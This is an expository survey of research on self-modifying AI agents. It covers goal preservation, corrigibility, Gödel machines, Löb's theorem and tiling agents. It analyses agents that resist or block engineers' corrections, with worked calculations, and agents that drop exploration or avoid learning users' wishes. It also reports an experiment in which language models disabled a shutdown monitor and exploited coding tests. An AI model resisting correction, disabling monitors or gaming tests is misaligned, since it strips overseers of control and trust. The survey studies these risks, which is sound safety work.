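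Theorem 15 shows that the ignorant value function gives the same value to two policies that differ only in the rewrite they choose after one particular history. Under modification-independence, the rewrite affects neither the percepts nor the scores, and the value function assumes that the present policy keeps acting whichever rewrite the agent chose. The two imagined futures are therefore identical at every step. The theorem also requires that policies ignore the record of past rewrites. Otherwise, a policy could act badly whenever its history contains a certain rewrite, and even an ignorant agent would value the two policies differently.

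An ignorant agent does not seek out harmful rewrites, but it has no reason to avoid them either, so it may accept one for a trivial advantage. Suppose the only way to submit a slightly better move, worth 0.61 at this step, also triggers the rewrite. The agent values that move at 0.61 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.01 and takes it, but will actually get 0.61 + 1.8 = 2.41. This example goes beyond the formal model, where the agent can combine any move with any rewrite, but it is closer to how accidents happen. The Mars rover that damages its computer by driving into a rock was probably following what looked like a good route.

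### Why a realistic agent keeps its goals

Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that a realistic agent performs well, because its value function is their measure of performance. But the agent's initial policy $\pi_1$ chooses only the first action. That action selects $\pi_2$, which chooses the second action and selects $\pi_3$, and so on. A long chain of rewrites could in principle end in a policy that $\pi_1$ would never have chosen directly.

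Theorem 16 rules this out. Assume that the belief and the utility function are modification-independent and that $\pi_1$ is optimal for the realistic value function. Then, after every sequence of percepts, the policy in place takes an action that is exactly as good as the one $\pi_1$ would have taken:

$$Q_1^{\mathrm{re}}\big(h_{<t}\,\pi_t(h_{<t})\big)=Q_1^{\mathrm{re}}\big(h_{<t}\,\pi_1(h_{<t})\big)$$

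Both sides use the original utility function, so the standard does not drift as the policy changes.

The proof is by induction. The first policy acts optimally by assumption. Suppose that the policy at step $t$ also acts optimally, but selects a successor that would act suboptimally after some percept $e'$. It could have made the same move in the world and selected $\pi_1$ instead, which would do at least as well after every percept and strictly better after $e'$. Because the agent gives every percept a positive probability, selecting $\pi_1$ would have had a strictly higher expected value. This contradicts the supposition that the policy at step $t$ acts optimally, so it cannot have selected that successor.

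A perfect optimiser also has nothing to gain from rewriting itself. Any sequence of rewrites it plans amounts to some rule for choosing moves in the world, and an agent that never rewrites itself could follow the same rule from the start. Everitt and colleagues prove that the two agents have the same realistic value. A rewrite can therefore lower that value but cannot raise it above what the best fixed policy achieves.

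The agent may still make rewrites that leave the value unchanged, which is why Everitt and colleagues describe optimal policies as "essentially" non-modifying. For example, the chess agent might halve every score in its utility function, since it would still prefer the same moves.

### What the theorem adds to Hibbard's result

Hibbard (2012) had already proved a version of goal preservation in *Model-based Utility Functions*. Responding to the delusion box, he asked whether an agent designed not to forge its observations might rewrite itself into one that would. In his model, a policy returns both an action and the policy that will act next, and he values policies as the realistic agent does. Proposition 4 shows that the optimal agent he defines always selects itself.

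The proof is by contradiction. If another policy were strictly better after some action, it would have to be strictly better after some observation that could follow. But Hibbard's agent by definition picks the best available pair of action and policy at that point, so no other policy can be strictly better.

Hibbard assumes that the discount factor is constant, that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and that the agent changes policy only for a strict improvement. He defends the last assumption by asking why an agent would bother to change itself for no gain. His result depends heavily on this assumption. An ignorant agent regards every rewrite as a tie, so under this assumption it would never rewrite itself either. Everitt and colleagues point out that Hibbard's statement holds for ignorant agents too, even though their value function gives them no reason to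 avoid a disastrous rewrite.

Theorem 16 of Everitt and colleagues makes no assumption about how the agent breaks ties between equally good policies. It shows that every optimal policy is essentially non-modifying, whereas Hibbard showed that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. Theorem 16 is more useful for safety because it holds whichever optimal policy the agent picks.

However, the guarantee covers only the histories that the agent reaches through its own choices, whatever percepts it receives. Suppose the chess agent has opened with its king's pawn. It could now adopt a policy of resigning at once in any game that began with the queen's pawn. Within the model this is harmless, because the current game did not begin that way. In practice, an engineer might override a move or a fault might corrupt the agent's memory, leaving the agent in a situation for which its rewritten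 policy has no sensible response.

### Knowledge, optimality and the original goal

The theorem also relies on three strong assumptions about the agent. One is that the agent knows what each rewrite does. Suppose a patch comes with a move worth 1 at this step instead of 0.6, and the agent gives probability 0.9 to the patch being harmless and 0.1 to its having the same effect on later play as the "always 1" function. Accepting is worth 0.9 × (1 + 5.4) + 0.1 × (1 + 1.8) = 6.04, and refusing is worth 0.6 + 5.4 = 6, so a realistic agent accepts. If it were wrongly certain that the patch was harmless, it would be no better protected than an ignorant agent. Everitt and colleagues propose relaxing this assumption next, by giving the agent a general ability to learn what its rewrites do instead of assuming it already knows.

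The proof also assumes that the agent optimises perfectly. It compares each possible successor with $\pi_1$ and relies on $\pi_1$ being the best there is. An agent that makes mistakes might pick a bad successor, and it might also have good reason to want a successor that makes fewer mistakes.

The third assumption is that $u_1$ captures what the designers want. A realistic chess agent would keep its original utility function, which is the latest reward, but it could still forge that reward. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not prevent this.

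Hibbard addresses forged inputs by computing utility from the state of the world as the agent's learned model represents it. In one of his examples, the environment contains a switch that keeps its value for four steps and then resets at random. The agent scores 1 whenever the switch's position matches the prediction it made one step earlier. If it watches the switch, it predicts correctly on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it constantly overwrites its own observations, it loses track of the switch and averages 0.5, so it chooses not to overwrite them. Hibbard gives two such examples but no general proof. He also notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need to observe, so it would lose this reason not to tamper with its observations.

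### Is goal preservation a demand of rationality?

Theorem 16 assumes that the agent scores the future by its current goals. Omohundro treats this as part of what it means to pursue a goal rationally, but Southan, Ward and Semler dispute it in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. They argue that an agent that abandons its goal never fails to pursue a goal it has, because by the time it stops pursuing the goal, it no longer has that goal.

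A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper simplifies one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints on the first day but does not press the button, and on the second day she leaves the wall unfinished. By the paper's account, she is never irrational, because on each day she does what serves the goals she has that day. The critic replies that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and knows that she will not get one without pressing it.

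I think the critic's reply is persuasive for anyone who cares about the wall itself, rather than about never failing by her own standards. Southan answers that an agent can judge the future by its current goal and still regard failures as irrelevant once it no longer has that goal. It is hard to turn this answer into a value function that leaves the agent indifferent. If the chess agent counts each step after the rewrite as 0, the rewrite is worth 0.6 and it refuses. If it counts each of those steps as 1, because nothing it then cares about is going wrong, the rewrite is worth 0.6 + 9 = 9.6 and it accepts eagerly. It is indifferent only if it counts each step as exactly 0.6, the figure the ignorant agent reaches by mispredicting its own play.

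Southan, Ward and Semler do not need an indifferent agent, however, because they claim only that abandoning a goal is not irrational, not that agents will abandon their goals. Their argument does not affect the theorem, and at most shows that rationality alone does not make an agent realistic in Everitt and colleagues' sense. Southan also accepts that an advanced system might preserve its goals for another reason, such as how people built it.

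### The cost of keeping the original goal

If the designers have made a mistake in $u_1$, they will want to correct it, but Everitt and colleagues say that a realistic agent will resist. Theorem 16 does not prove this, since it covers only rewrites that the agent makes itself, but the same calculation applies to rewrites by other people if the agent foresees them. Suppose engineers plan a correction that would lower the chess agent's expected score from 6 to 2.4 by its current standard. The agent would do better to spend eight steps scoring nothing, if that would block the correction for good, because its expected score would then be $0.9^8 \times 6$, or about 2.58. With nine steps the score would fall to about 2.32, and the agent would do better to accept the correction.

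Whether an agent resists therefore depends on everything it values and on what it would lose by resisting. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes a related objection to the informal argument that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to preserve itself. It argues that self-preservation may serve one of an agent's goals but not its goals taken together. The formal model allows for this, because $u_1$ scores the whole outcome. An agent whose utility function gave enough weight to cooperating with its engineers would accept their correction. But the designers would have to set that weight correctly in advance, and the weight is part of the same function they might later need to correct.

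A realistic agent may also stop learning what people want. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 60% chance that its users want tea and a 40% chance that they want coffee. Its current utility function assigns 0.6 to tea and 0.4 to coffee, and learning the answer will replace this function with a new one. If the agent never learns, it makes tea and expects a utility of 0.6. If it learns, its later self will make tea with probability 0.6 and coffee with probability 0.4, which the current function values at 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. The agent therefore prefers to modify itself so that it never learns.

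This problem comes from replacing the utility function. Designers can avoid it by writing a single function of the whole history that gives 1 for whichever drink the evidence shows the users want. Learning first is then worth 1 and guessing is worth 0.6. Hibbard describes a similar proposal by Dewey, in which the agent has a pool of possible utility functions and learns from observed behaviour how much weight to give each.

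Learning facts about the world raises no such difficulty. Hibbard points out that an agent has to judge a new way of predicting by comparing predictions with its past observations, since it cannot do so by looking ahead with its old one. This comparison is ordinary learning and does not require the agent to rewrite itself.

A self-modifying agent may also remove its own exploration. An agent that always does what currently looks best can get stuck with a false picture of the world, so designers often make it act at random some of the time. Suppose the chess agent makes random moves on 5% of steps, each of which earns 0.2 instead of 0.6 and has no later effects. By the agent's own estimate, these moves lower its average to 0.58 per step and its total value to 5.8. It therefore expects to gain 0.2 by removing them from its program, even if they are the only way it could discover that its estimate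 is wrong.

### Goals that accept correction

An ignorant agent would not resist correction, since it values its future the same whether or not it is rewritten. But it would also be indifferent to a hacker's rewrite or to damaging itself. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) tries to make an agent accept its designers' corrections without making it indifferent to everything else.

Simple penalties and rewards can lead an agent to prevent or seek out shutdown requests. Hudson describes an agent in a grid world that must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A button elsewhere disables the requests. If the designers penalise the agent for refusing a request, it makes a detour to press the button. If they reward it for complying, it goes out of its way to trigger requests.

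Hudson's solution begins by letting the agent refuse any update at no cost, so that it gains nothing by spending effort on blocking one. He then replaces its goal with a new one, under which each action earns an immediate reward:

$$R_C(s,a_i)=Q_G(s,a_0)+\delta\cdot\mathbb{I}(i=1)$$

Here $a_i$ is an action combined with a decision to refuse updates ($i=0$) or accept them ($i=1$), $G$ is the original goal, $\delta$ is a small bonus, and $\mathbb{I}(i=1)$ is 1 if the agent accepts and 0 otherwise. Whether or not the agent accepts the update, it receives what the action would have been worth under the original goal if it had refused. Its discount factor is 0, so it values only this immediate reward and not what happens to its goal afterwards.

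In the chess example, playing on is worth 6 by the original goal if the agent refuses the engineers' correction and 2.4 if it accepts. If disabling the correction channel takes one step that scores nothing, doing so is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so an agent that could not refuse would disable the channel rather than accept the correction. With a bonus of 0.1, the transformed agent earns 6.1 for playing on and accepting, 6 for playing on and refusing, and at most 5.5 for disabling the channel. It therefore plays as well as before and accepts the correction.

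In Everitt and colleagues' terms, the transformed agent treats official corrections much as an ignorant agent would, but other changes to its goal as a realistic agent would. The quantity $Q_G(s,a_0)$ leaves out updates that arrive through designated channels but includes the damage from a hacker's rewrite, so the agent has reason to guard against one.

Hudson proves that the transformed goal gives the agent no reason to avoid official updates, and that until the first update request arrives, the agent performs as well by the original goal as it would have without the transformation. The second result assumes that outcomes depend on what the agent does and not on which goal it holds, a condition close to modification-independence. The original goal also must not include its own survival as an end in itself. Disabling the channel must have at least some disadvantage for the agent, because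 otherwise the agent has no reason to leave it alone. To ensure that any new agents the agent builds also accept correction, Hudson assumes that the designers can identify every action that would create an agent that doesn't.

Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their instructions. The models had to complete coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and a monitor would shut them down if it detected that they intended to do so. When the instructions gave the ordinary goal and mentioned that the models could disable the monitor, they disabled it in 73% of cases on average. With the transformed goal, the figure fell to 1%. The models still exploited the tests about 92% of the time, as expected, because the transformation changes only how an agent responds to correction. Because the experiment changed only the instructions,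 it does not show whether training could give a language model such a goal.

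## Rewrites that must be proved beneficial

The realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' model keeps its goals because it is assumed to know what each rewrite will do. A Gödel machine has to work this out. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility. This requirement seems cautious, but it is very hard to satisfy when the rewritten program will also make its decisions by proof, because a formal theory can prove very little about its own reliability.

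### How a Gödel machine works

A Gödel machine starts with two programs. A solver deals with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. A proof searcher shares the processor with the solver and looks for useful rewrites. Each candidate rewrite is itself a program, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*, and it may change the solver, the proof searcher or both.

The proofs start from axioms stored in the initial program. These describe how each instruction changes the memory, which events bring reward, what resources each computation uses, and what the designers know about the environment, which may be only a set of possible probability distributions. The axioms also include the utility function, typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's lifetime, and the full text of the initial program. Including the program's own text isn't circular, because a program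 can be written to print its own text.

The machine can also turn observations of its own memory into theorems. It has to attach a time to each theorem because the memory keeps changing during the reading. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, an instruction issued at cycle 7,770,000 yields a theorem about four bits of memory at cycle 7,775,555. The machine cannot directly read a value that reading would change, though it can sometimes deduce the value from its code.

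The searcher finds proofs by running programs that write them, and it gives each program $w$ time in proportion to a prior probability $P(w)$. In phase $i$ it runs every program whose probability is at least $2^{-i}$, for up to $2^iP(w)$ steps. If a program with probability 1/8 needs 1,000 steps to produce the right proof, it first gets enough time in phase 13, when its limit is 8,192/8 = 1,024 steps. Phases 1 to 13 take at most 2 + 4 + … + 8,192 = 16,382 steps in total, not counting the time to clean up after each trial. The slowdown for a given program is a constant factor, however hard the problem is, but that factor is enormous if the program's prior probability is tiny.

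The searcher is looking for a proof of what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

$$u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(\mathit{switchbit}(t_1)=1),\,Env(t_1)\big]>u\big[s(t_1)\oplus(\mathit{switchbit}(t_1)=0),\,Env(t_1)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the state of the machine, $Env$ is the state of the environment, and $\oplus$ means "with this bit set as shown". If the switch bit is 1 at time $t_1$, the machine runs *switchprog*. If it is 0, the machine carries on as before and keeps searching. $t_1$ is slightly in the future because checking takes time. When the searcher finds a proof, a small routine confirms that there is still time before $t_1$, sets the bit to 1, waits until $t_1$ has passed and runs *switchprog*.

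Suppose a machine has 1,000,000 cycles left and earns 1 unit of reward every 100 cycles, so it will earn 10,000 if it never rewrites itself. A rewrite that takes 10,000 cycles to install and then doubles the rate would earn it 990,000/50 = 19,800. But the axioms also imply that the searcher, if it keeps running, will find a program after 100,000 cycles that quadruples the original rate and takes just as long to install. Waiting for that program would earn 1,000 + 890,000/25 = 36,600, so the machine should not make the smaller improvement now if doing so would delete the searcher. If the searcher would survive and still find the second program after 100,000 cycles, the machine can make both improvements and earn 1,800 + 35,600 = 37,400.

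Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem generalises this example. Leaving the bit at 0 keeps open every rewrite that the present searcher might find later, so a rewrite that passes the test is better than waiting for any of them. The guarantee is narrower than "global" suggests, because a better program may exist that the searcher would never find. The theorem assumes only that the axioms are consistent, but the guarantee needs their consequences to be true. Axioms that misdescribe the hardware can still be consistent, and a machine could use them to prove that a ruinous rewrite is beneficial.

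A Gödel machine ignores every improvement whose value it cannot prove. Schmidhuber doesn't think this is a worry, because if no proof exists, humans cannot do much either. He also expects some proofs to be easy, such as a proof that doubling the speed of a subroutine saves more time than the change takes to install. But the machine must prove that making a rewrite now is better than continuing to search for proofs. If it continued, it might make later rewrites based on its future proofs, so it has to reason about the consequences of acting on those proofs.

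### Löb's theorem

Let $T$ be a consistent formal theory that includes basic arithmetic, and write $\Box_T\varphi$ for the statement that $T$ proves the sentence $\varphi$. Anyone who trusts $T$ believes that $\varphi$ is true if $T$ proves it. Löb's theorem, published in 1955, severely limits how far $T$ can prove this about itself:

$$\text{if } T\vdash\Box_T\varphi\rightarrow\varphi,\ \text{ then } T\vdash\varphi$$

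The symbol $\vdash$ means "proves", and $\Box_T\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$ means "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$ is true". $T$ can prove that its own proofs of $\varphi$ are correct in this sense only if it already proves $\varphi$. When $\varphi$ is "0 = 1", $\Box_T\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$ amounts to "$T$ is consistent", so a theory that proves its own consistency also proves that 0 = 1. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

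The proof uses three facts about provability. If $T$ proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable. It can also prove that what follows from provable sentences by a single inference is provable, and that every provable sentence is provably provable. Now construct a sentence $\psi$ that refers to itself and amounts to "if this sentence is provable, then $\varphi$":

$$T\vdash\psi\leftrightarrow(\Box_T\psi\rightarrow\varphi)$$

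Reasoning inside $T$, suppose that $\psi$ is provable. Then $\Box_T\psi\rightarrow\varphi$ is provable, and so is $\Box_T\psi$, so $\varphi$ is provable too. So $T$ proves $\Box_T\psi\rightarrow\Box_T\varphi$. By assumption, $T$ also proves $\Box_T\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$, so it proves $\Box_T\psi\rightarrow\varphi$. This is what $\psi$ states, so $T$ proves $\psi$. Then $T$ also proves $\Box_T\psi$, and hence $\varphi$.

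The proof depends only on these three facts and the self-referring sentence, so it also applies to some systems that don't involve formal proof. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief satisfy the same conditions and become inconsistent once an agent can form self-referring sentences. A common logic of belief, for example, has an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction. If we read $\Box$ as "the agent believes", this axiom is $\Box(0=1)\rightarrow(0=1)$, and the logic can then prove 0 = 1 by Löb's theorem. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid this inconsistency.

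### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff applied the theorem to self-modification in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). In their basic case, an agent takes an action only if it can prove in $T$ that the action achieves its goal $G$. The agent considers building a successor that follows the same rule with the same theory but is better at finding proofs. "Tiling" refers to the hope that each agent could approve a successor of its own kind, which would approve another, like identical tiles covering a floor.

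Suppose the agent runs a dam, and $G$ is that the valley below never floods. It cannot check each of its successor's future decisions, because it would not need a cleverer successor if it could already work out what that successor would do. It has to approve the successor for a general reason, namely that the successor will take an action $b$ only if it has a proof that $b$ keeps the valley dry. The agent can establish this much from the successor's code:

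$$T\vdash b\rightarrow\Box_T(b\rightarrow G)$$

To conclude that the valley will stay dry, it also needs to know that such proofs can be relied on:

$$T\vdash\Box_T(b\rightarrow G)\rightarrow(b\rightarrow G)$$

By Löb's theorem, $T$ proves this only if it already proves $b\rightarrow G$. If the agent had the general principle for every action, it could prove that every action keeps the valley dry, including opening all the gates during a storm. An agent with a sound theory therefore cannot approve the successor on these grounds, even though the successor reasons exactly as the agent does.

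The agent could approve a successor that used a weaker theory $T'$ if its own theory $T$ proves that whatever $T'$ proves is true. But that successor would need a still weaker theory for the next generation. Each rewrite would therefore reduce what the agent can prove, even if its purpose was to make the agent more capable.

### The obstacle for an embedded agent

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), Fallenstein and Soares reach the same obstacle from Orseau and Ring's model, in which the future agent is simply part of the environment. Their agent has a fallback policy, which might be to do nothing, and a clever but untrusted component called the suggester. After an observation $o$, the suggester may propose an action $a$ together with a proof in $T$ that

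$$EU(o,a)\ge EU(o,\pi_{fb}(o))$$

where $EU$ is expected utility and $\pi_{fb}$ is the fallback policy. A verifier checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes the proposed action, and otherwise it follows the fallback policy. If everything that $T$ proves is true, this agent never does worse by its own measure than its fallback policy would.

Now let $a$ be the action of becoming a new agent of the same design. Suppose the old fallback policy is worth 0.5, and the new one would be worth 0.6 after any observation. In the model, the boundary between agent and environment may also break down, so that the new agent never carries out its policy. If this has a probability of 1% and a value of 0, and the new agent never does worse than its own fallback policy, then the rewrite is worth at least 0.99 × 0.6 = 0.594, which is more than 0.5.

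The designers relied on this property when they built the first agent, and they justified it by trusting $T$. The agent cannot repeat their argument inside $T$. If it could, then by Löb's theorem $T$ could prove that every possible action is at least as good as the new fallback policy's choice, which would make that policy the worst available.

Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines have the same problem and a less obvious one. A Gödel machine that declines a rewrite remains a Gödel machine, so to prove that a rewrite is strictly better, it must prove a limit on what it would achieve by staying as it is. But because it cannot prove that its own axioms are consistent, it cannot rule out that it will later find a contradiction in them, use the contradiction to "prove" that some rewrite is beneficial, and happen to choose the best rewrite possible. It therefore cannot prove that any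 rewrite is better than waiting.

This obstacle doesn't necessarily rule out Schmidhuber's faster subroutine. If the machine can prove that the new program will make the same decisions as the old one, only sooner, it may be able to compare the two programs without proving that those decisions are good. The obstacle applies to rewrites meant to produce different and better decisions.

### The procrastination paradox

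An agent cannot safely get the trust it needs from an extra axiom, because by Löb's theorem a theory that includes the principle "whatever this theory proves is true" proves everything. Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox, which Fallenstein and Soares restate, shows without reference to formal proofs how the same kind of trust can lead to a bad decision.

An agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step. It reasons that its next version will either press the button or find a good argument that the button will still get pressed later. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so waiting does no harm. Every later version reasons the same way, so the agent never presses the button.

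An agent that uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot complete this argument because it cannot prove that its successor's argument will be sound, so it presses the button instead. In this case the Löbian obstacle prevents a mistake, so a good way around it must let agents approve safe successors without letting them put off acting forever.

The paradox arises only if the future is endless and the agent is indifferent to delay. If there is a last step, the version that reaches it has no successor to rely on and has to press the button itself. If each step of delay multiplies the value of pressing the button by 0.9, pressing it now is worth 1 and waiting is worth at most 0.9.

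### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest response is to let each successor use a weaker theory, but to start with a very strong one. Let $T_0$ be ZFC, and let each $T_{n+1}$ be $T_n$ plus the principle that whatever $T_n$ proves is true. An agent that uses $T_7$ can build one that uses $T_6$, and so on down to $T_0$. This is sound if one accepts a slightly stronger assumption than the consistency of ZFC, but it allows only seven rewrites of this kind. Starting higher allows more rewrites, but the number is still finite even if the theories are indexed by infinite ordinals, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

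Fallenstein found a more useful construction in 2013. He showed that there is an infinite sequence of true theories in which each one can trust the next for a restricted class of sentences:

$$T_n\vdash\Box_{T_{n+1}}\varphi\rightarrow\varphi$$

The index now goes up instead of down, so an agent can keep rewriting itself forever. This kind of trust covers only sentences of the form "for every step $\ell$, $\psi(\ell)$ holds", where a computer can check each $\psi(\ell)$. For example, $\psi(\ell)$ can be "the valley has not flooded by step $\ell$" if the environment is computable. "Someone presses the button eventually" does not have the required form, so an agent cannot use this trust to procrastinate in the way described above, but it also cannot use it for open-ended goals of that kind.

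Fallenstein and Soares extend this to an agent with a discounted utility function. If the discount factor is 0.9 and no step can score more than 1, everything after the first 50 steps is worth at most $0.9^{50}/0.1$, about 0.05. The agent can therefore replace one comparison of infinite sums with a claim about every finite horizon, which has the required form. The utilities and discount factors must be computable. Fallenstein and Soares only sketch the proof, and they describe the approach as a partial solution.

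Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, instead allows the other agent to think but not act, and the first agent decides whether to act on the other agent's conclusions. Weaver can handle this case with a formal system built to reason about when a conclusion justifies an action. For a self-modifying agent, this restriction could mean protecting the code that takes actions and allowing rewrites only elsewhere. The agent can still improve its reasoning, but it loses the freedom to rewrite everything, which was the original point of the Gödel machine.

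Another approach replaces truth with probability. *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (Christiano, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2013) showed that an agent can have coherent beliefs about its own probabilities if it knows them only to within arbitrarily small margins. This avoids Löb's theorem in its original form, but Fallenstein showed in 2014 that an agent using this system can still procrastinate in almost the same way, so moving from proof to probability is not enough by itself. Reflective oracles later used a similar idea to let agents predict one another.

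Payor (2025), in *Working through a small tiling result*, examines what the agent should try to prove. In his toy example, a program is good if it takes a chocolate and accepts only good successors. The program fails when it tries to prove, with a proof of fixed length, that later proofs of any length will be trustworthy. Payor instead has the program prove that there will be a safety proof for each new successor when it comes along. This allows the program to tile, but only because it proves a weaker statement. Inside the theory, "there will be a proof that the successor is good" does not imply that the successor is good, so someone still has to trust the theory from outside.

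### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a more developed account of self-trust without proof. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises them each day as more theorems become available. It can give a mathematical claim a probability of 0.7 long before anyone proves or refutes it.

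The definition treats probabilities as prices in a market. On day $n$, a share in the sentence $\varphi$ costs $P_n(\varphi)$, and it is worth 1 if $\varphi$ turns out true. The prices form a logical inductor if no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. For example, suppose that shares in some easily recognised kind of sentence always cost 0.6, but 90% of those sentences turned out true. A trader could keep buying these shares and gain 0.3 per share on average, so a logical inductor has to correct the error eventually. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists and give an algorithm for one, but the algorithm is far too slow to use.

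Their self-trust theorem compares today's beliefs with those on a later day $f(n)$. Leaving out some details, it is

$$P_n\big(\varphi_n\mid P_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)>p\big)\gtrsim p$$

where $\gtrsim$ means that any shortfall goes to zero as $n$ grows. If the inductor supposes that it will later give $\varphi_n$ a probability above 0.8, it should now give $\varphi_n$ a conditional probability of at least about 0.8. Suppose it thinks there is a 30% chance that its later probability will be that high. It should then give a probability of at least about 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 to the combined event that its later probability is above 0.8 and $\varphi_n$ is true. It can trust its later judgement in this way without knowing what evidence will change its mind.

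The exact theorem blurs the threshold, because a sharp one would bring back the paradoxes. An example is the sentence "on day $f(n)$, the probability of this sentence will be below 0.5". If the later probability were above 0.5, the sentence would be false, so learning that probability would be a reason to reject the sentence. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore give little weight to a later probability just above the threshold, and full weight only once it exceeds the threshold by a small margin. A logical inductor gives sentences like this one probabilities very close to 0.5, so they receive almost no weight and the theorem still holds.

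This is an advance on the proof-based agents, which could not express any general confidence in their own later conclusions. But the theorem guarantees only that the errors vanish in the long run, and does not bound their size when the agent has to approve a rewrite. It also covers only later beliefs that come from the same algorithm running for longer. An agent might reasonably trust those beliefs and still doubt a successor with a new algorithm, or doubt that its later self would choose actions well.

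### Tiling results for choices

Demski has tried to extend self-trust from beliefs to choices. In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), he says a set of properties tiles if, when an agent and its successor both have them, neither will modify itself in a way that removes them. He regards self-trust as the main bottleneck, because an agent that trusts its later decisions has no reason to restrict them now.

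His project uses ideas from updateless decision theory (UDT), in which an agent chooses the policy that looks best according to its initial beliefs and does not reconsider it after each observation. Suppose a stranger can predict what the agent will do, and he tosses a fair coin. On heads, he asks the agent for $100. On tails, he gives it $10,000, but only if he predicts that it would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of (10,000 − 100)/2 = $4,950. An agent that updates on seeing heads will refuse to pay, so before the toss it would like to rewrite itself into an agent that pays. An updateless agent would pay without the rewrite.

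Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) prove a general result of this kind in *Understanding Trust*. As the manuscript *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* restates it, an updateless agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action to the best ordinary one. In their model, a self-modification combines an ordinary action now with a commitment to a particular action after some other observation. The proof assumes that making the commitment is worth as much as choosing that action when the time comes, which resembles modification-independence. The proof also assumes that the agent believes its later choice will be the best one to go with its present action, so it gains nothing by committing in advance.

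The theorem requires logical omniscience: the agent must already know every logical consequence of its beliefs. This is an awkward assumption for a theory of trust, because such an agent could calculate what it was going to do. The unsigned, unreviewed manuscript tries to remove the assumption by giving the agent estimates that improve through learning. It shows that errors in the agent's trust in its later choices add up rather than multiply. If the agent misjudges the value of coordinating with its later self by 0.02 and makes no other error, it can overestimate a rewrite's value by at most 0.02. Under further assumptions, the average error goes to zero.

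In one version of the result, the agent tries every combination of ordinary actions infinitely often, though less and less frequently. The conclusion is then not surprising, because an agent that has repeatedly tried everything in a stable environment will learn which combination is best. This version also requires that no combination does permanent damage. The manuscript claims that its main learning condition is necessary as well as sufficient, but the argument is weak, since an agent can estimate its rewards badly and still choose the best action.

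A larger limitation is that both versions of the agent share the same system of beliefs, and the rewrite only fixes one later choice. The manuscript does not yet cover a successor with its own inductor, or the case that gave rise to the Löbian obstacle, in which the original agent had to trust a successor's new proofs.

### Is proof the wrong standard?

One objection is that real agents don't need proofs. Engineers routinely improve software without proving that each change is beneficial, and nobody can write down axioms for the whole world. Schmidhuber himself co-wrote *Huxley-Gödel Machine* with Wang, Piękos and colleagues, which uses test results to decide which of a coding agent's self-modifications to build on. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also drops exact self-verification and requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

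Gumbau Mezquita (2026) supports the objection with impossibility results in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of a highly expressive system infallibly, completely and tractably. He relies partly on Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. But a Gödel machine does not need to decide every case. It can reject any rewrite it fails to verify, though it will miss some good ones. The Löbian obstacle is more troublesome in practice because it excludes the rewrites a self-improving agent would most want to make.

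Proof also cannot correct a badly chosen goal. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes a process in which a system never modifies its goals, but its true score falls because its proxy measure differs from the real objective. A Gödel machine could go wrong in the same way if its axioms contained the wrong utility function.

Fallenstein and Soares defend formal logic as a natural tool for reasoning about source code, especially when an agent needs to be very confident that its successor will have some property, though they accept that it is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world. Confidence matters more as rewrites accumulate. If each rewrite has an independent 0.1% chance of ruining the agent's goals, the chance that the goals survive 1,000 rewrites is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. An agent that makes only a few rewrites can use a much less reliable test.

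They also argue that formal proof isn't the only source of the difficulties. An agent that trusts its successor's reasoning enough can put off pressing the button forever, and the probabilistic system of Christiano and colleagues has the same problem. I think this is the strongest part of their reply, although it shows only that other methods can fail in the same way, not that every practical method will.

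Demski doesn't ask for absolute proof either. On MATS's *Abram Demski* page, which describes the research he supervises for a training programme, he says safety can't be proved without assumptions. He wants a rigorous argument in which the assumptions are tracked. He is wary of relying on observation alone because intelligent agents can break previously reliable patterns. For example, a program's passing a test a thousand times may be poor evidence about a successor that can recognise the test.

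A commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* suggests avoiding much of the problem by keeping the top level of the learning algorithm fixed and letting the system become more capable underneath it. The agent would then never have to approve a replacement for its most basic way of reasoning. But the designers would have to make sure that the agent could not change the top level or build another system that lacks it, and Omohundro's warning about agents that work around such barriers applies here too.

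## Self-modification by agents that make errors

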